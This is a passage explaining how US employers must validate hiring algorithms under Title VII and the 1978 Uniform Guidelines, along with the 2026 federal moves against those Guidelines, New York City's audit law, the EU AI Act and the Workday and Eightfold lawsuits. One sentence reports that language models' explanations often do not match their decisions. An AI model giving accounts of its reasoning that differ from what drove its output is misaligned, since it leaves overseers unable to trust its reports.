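Four federal agencies agreed on how an employer could pass the second step. The result was the EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), named here for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII. The agencies accept three kinds of evidence:

| Kind of evidence | What the employer must show | Call centre example |
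|---|---|---|
| Criterion-related | Scores predict important parts of job performance, or correlate with them | Applicants with higher scores later get better ratings |
| Content | The test is a representative sample of important parts of the job | Applicants handle mock calls from customers |
| Construct | The test measures a characteristic that matters for success in the job | A questionnaire measures patience, and patient staff do better |

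The first kind is an ordinary validation study. The third usually needs one too, because the employer must show that the characteristic is related to performance.

A validation study starts with an analysis of the job, to establish which duties or results matter enough to use as performance measures. The agencies then generally look for a correlation that is significant at the 5% level. If the call centre's language model correlated at 0.15 with the ratings of recruits, it would just miss that standard with 150 recruits but meet it with 200. Even then, a correlation that weak might not justify a large adverse impact.

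Under the EEOC's technical standards, employers should also consider the possibility of label bias, both when they choose a performance measure and when they apply it. They should prepare rating forms and instructions carefully because supervisors' opinions may be prejudiced. Selection scores must not influence supervisors' ratings, so managers should not see an algorithm's scores for their recruits.

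Other parts of the Guidelines matter even more for algorithms than they did for paper tests. Many hiring algorithms rank applicants by score, and evidence that justifies a pass mark may not justify ranking if ranking has more adverse impact. Under the Guidelines, employers should also look for alternatives as part of the validation study and, where two procedures are about equally valid, use the one with less adverse impact. A developer can easily fit dozens of models to the same data, so there will often be an alternative to consider.

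The EEOC does not accept promotional literature, testimonials, sellers' credentials or figures on how widely employers use a product as evidence of validity, which excludes much of what vendors put on their websites.

But the agencies don't require a validation study from an employer whose tool has no adverse impact, so they accept a useless tool if it passes every group at the same rate. They also don't expect an employer to hire people just to make a study possible, so an employer breaks no rule if it never learns how its rejected applicants would have done.

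### Evidence from the content of the job

An employer with 12 staff cannot produce a meaningful correlation, and one filling a new job has no performance records. Evidence from content is most useful in these cases. The call centre could list the tasks that matter, such as explaining a policy, finding out what a caller needs and recording the details correctly. It could then build a half-hour exercise from those tasks and have experienced staff agree on what a good answer contains. Others can inspect how the exercise relates to the job, although that connection doesn't prove that high scorers will perform better. The estimates for work sample tests suggest that such exercises often predict performance moderately well.

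The argument gets weaker the less the test resembles the work. The Guidelines do not allow an employer to justify a test of general traits, such as intelligence, personality or leadership, mainly by its content. pymetrics' games, for example, would be hard to defend this way for most jobs, because the work doesn't involve playing them.

An opaque model is also hard to defend on its content, because the employer has to say what the test consists of. If a model combines 300 features of a résumé, the employer would have to explain how each important feature samples the job. The employer might be able to do this for "has sold insurance" but not for a verb that past recruits happened to use. With a neural network, even the developer may be unable to list what the score depends on.

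A language model that marks mock calls falls in between. The exercise resembles the job, and the company can write down the marking scheme. The company would still have to check that the model follows the scheme, for instance by comparing its marks with those of trained staff and by changing irrelevant details to see whether the mark changes. The model's explanations are poor evidence, since researchers have found that language models' explanations often don't match their decisions.

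### The government turns against the Guidelines

On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, had asked for the opinion in February.

The main reason was that employers who fear a lawsuit over unequal results may start making decisions based on race. The opinion's example is New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters did better than others. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that discarding the results was itself discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel adds that nearly every job qualification has a disparate impact on some group, so almost all employers face this pressure.

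The opinion's second objection is to the amount of documentation required. By its count, an employer must document 34 items for a criterion-related validity study, 19 for a content validity study and 25 for a construct validity study. These include a full account of each performance measure and of any statistical correction for unreliable ratings or a restricted range of scores. The opinion quotes a law professor who calls such requirements "incomprehensible" to the typical employer, and argues that the cost discourages firms from trying new methods.

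The office replaces the Guidelines with a much looser reading of the statute, under which a practice need only be "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. The office presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and high school graduation requirements are related to the job, even though the company in *Griggs* lost over a diploma requirement and an aptitude test. Algorithmic scores are not among the examples, but the presumption covers selection procedures in general.

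The applicant's case would become harder. From the start of the lawsuit, she would have to identify the specific practice that caused the gap, although people rejected online rarely know whether a person, a keyword filter or a model rejected them. She would also have to prove that her alternative is equally effective and no more costly, and she would lose if that were "reasonably debatable". With 200 employees, a study can't reliably distinguish a validity of 0.40 from one of 0.35, so whether an alternative hiring model is equally effective would nearly always be debatable.

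The complaint about paperwork is partly justified. Few employers have the staff or the sample sizes for a good validation study. The Guidelines have also hardly changed since 1978, while psychologists have repeatedly revised their own standards and stopped treating the three kinds of evidence as separate kinds of validity. The claim that nearly everything has a disparate impact is less well supported. In the pymetrics records, only about one position in ten showed adverse impact against Black applicants, though the company had tried to remove such gaps.

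The looser reading also has a serious drawback. An employer would only have to give a plausible reason for its hiring methods, not show that they have anything to do with performance, even though Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said in the Justice Department's announcement that the opinion "will now allow businesses to hire based on performance". Plausible reasons are often wrong. Sackett and his co-authors put the validity of years of experience at 0.07, for example, though it sounds like an excellent guide to who will do a job well.

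### Where the Guidelines stand

The agencies that adopted the Guidelines have been abandoning them one at a time:

| Agency | What it did in 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Issued the opinion against the Guidelines | 9 June |
| Office of Personnel Management | Removed references to them from the rules for federal hiring | 31 July |
| Labor Department | Ended its own version, which applied to federal contractors | 26 October |
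| EEOC | Sent its planned rescission to the White House for review | October |

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) issued an interim rule that took effect immediately and allowed 60 days for comments. Federal agencies must still use hiring methods that are job-related, professionally developed and based on a sound analysis of the job. The law firm NT Lakis, in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, expects little effect on private employers. The Labor Department made its change as part of a larger repeal, OFCCP's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations*, after President Trump revoked the order on which the department's contractor rules were based.

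The EEOC's step matters most to private employers, but it does not appear to be final. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the commission planned to publish a final rule in November, to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* later reported that the proposal had gone to the White House. By early December there was no sign of a published rule.

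The Guidelines' record-keeping requirements remain in place for now. On 24 June, two weeks after the Justice Department's opinion, the White House's regulatory office renewed its approval of them until June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association. The EEOC wants to drop these requirements too, but must invite public comments first.

### What still binds employers

Title VII has not changed, and employers can still lose a disparate-impact case. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) that the opinion lacks the force of law. Another firm, Epstein Becker Green, notes in *The Death of Disparate Impact* that the opinion binds only the EEOC. The commission is now unlikely to bring disparate-impact cases, but rejected applicants and state agencies can.

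If the Guidelines are withdrawn, an employer that is sued will still have to prove that its tool is job-related, but will have no official account of how to do so. The National Law Review describes this as losing a safe harbour, and advises employers to keep their validation records. Until cases reach the courts, nobody will know whether judges will continue to apply the Guidelines' principles, which reflect decades of research and court decisions, or adopt the Justice Department's reading.

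Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years, and since January 2026, Illinois has banned the use of AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring.

### What psychologists ask of AI assessments

SIOP, the society for workplace psychologists, holds AI to the same standards as any other selection test. Its 2023 *Considerations and Recommendations for the Validation and Use of AI-Based Assessments for Employee Selection* first requires that scores accurately predict job performance or another relevant outcome. Scores should also be consistent when the same person is assessed again, reflect characteristics that matter for the job, and be fair to different groups.

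These standards apply whether or not the tool has adverse impact, so they require more than Title VII does. They also require evidence that a test is job-related, which the Justice Department would presume.

SIOP also wants developers to document every step and decision in enough detail for an outsider to check the work. For a supervised model, that would include where the labels came from, which employees the developer left out, how many models it tried and how it tested the one it chose. For a language model, the record should include the exact prompt and model version. A vendor that switches to a newer model has changed the test, and the old validity evidence may no longer apply.

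No regulator enforces these recommendations. They matter mainly because expert witnesses rely on professional standards in court and because large employers can write them into contracts with vendors.

### Laws that only compare selection rates

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using a covered hiring algorithm unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates the tool's selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by that of the most-selected group. If the tool produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

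The auditor doesn't have to find out whether the scores predict anything, so a lottery would normally get a nearly perfect audit. The call centre's tool would get a ratio of 0.63. This law would require the company to publish that number, but not to justify it or change the tool. Under Title VII, a discrimination case would start with the same number.

| Rule | Compares groups' selection rates? | Asks for evidence of a link to the job? |
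|---|---|---|
| Title VII, under the 1978 Guidelines | Yes | Yes, if there is adverse impact |
| Title VII, as the Justice Department now reads it | Yes | Only a plausible reason |
| New York City's audit law | Yes | No |
| SIOP's recommendations | Yes | Yes, always |

An audit can also miss gaps because auditors may combine data from several employers. The pymetrics records showed that combining positions can hide large gaps within them. Still, a published ratio gives a rejected applicant a starting point for a challenge, and it takes far less work to calculate than a validity coefficient. An employer can have it within days of first using a tool, without waiting a year for performance ratings.

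### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act classifies software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Its developer must manage risks, use relevant and representative training data, check the data for bias, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the developer must state in the instructions. Employers must assign competent people to oversee the system and must tell applicants about its use. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A ban on software that infers emotions in the workplace, except for medical and safety uses, has applied since February 2025.

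Unlike the duty to justify a tool under Title VII, these duties apply before anyone complains and even when groups are selected at equal rates. But the Act does not specify which outcome a hiring system must predict accurately. A developer could report that its model agrees with recruiters 90% of the time without reporting how the people chosen perform on the job. For most hiring systems, the developer also carries out the required assessment without an outside body. Technical standards could address the Act's failure to specify an outcome by requiring developers to name the label their model is trained to predict and show why it is a reasonable stand-in for job performance.

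### Workday and Eightfold

Two American lawsuits might reveal more about how commercial tools work. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers using Workday's software and was rejected every time. Workday denies that its tools discriminate and says its customers make the hiring decisions. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim, which remains unproven.

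The events of 2026 are less likely to affect this case because it involves age discrimination, which the Justice Department's opinion expressly doesn't address. The Guidelines don't cover age either. Under age discrimination law, a defendant can win by showing it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than proving business necessity. Workday might therefore defend itself without a full validation study. If it does rely on one, Mobley's experts could examine it, but courts often keep such material confidential, and a settlement would probably keep the study from the public altogether.

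In January 2026 two job applicants sued the company Eightfold in California, alleging that it gathers information about applicants and gives employers a score for each one's likelihood of success, without telling the applicants or letting them correct mistakes. They argue that the Fair Credit Reporting Act applies because these scores are consumer reports, like the ones credit agencies sell. Eightfold disputes the allegations.

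That law lets people see and dispute the information a reporting agency holds about them, and it requires the agency to follow reasonable procedures to keep it accurate. If the applicants win, someone whose file wrongly leaves out five years of sales experience could have it corrected. Eightfold might also have to explain what its scores are based on. But a score based on an accurate file can still fail to predict job performance, and Eightfold could comply with the law without ever comparing its scores with how well people did the job.
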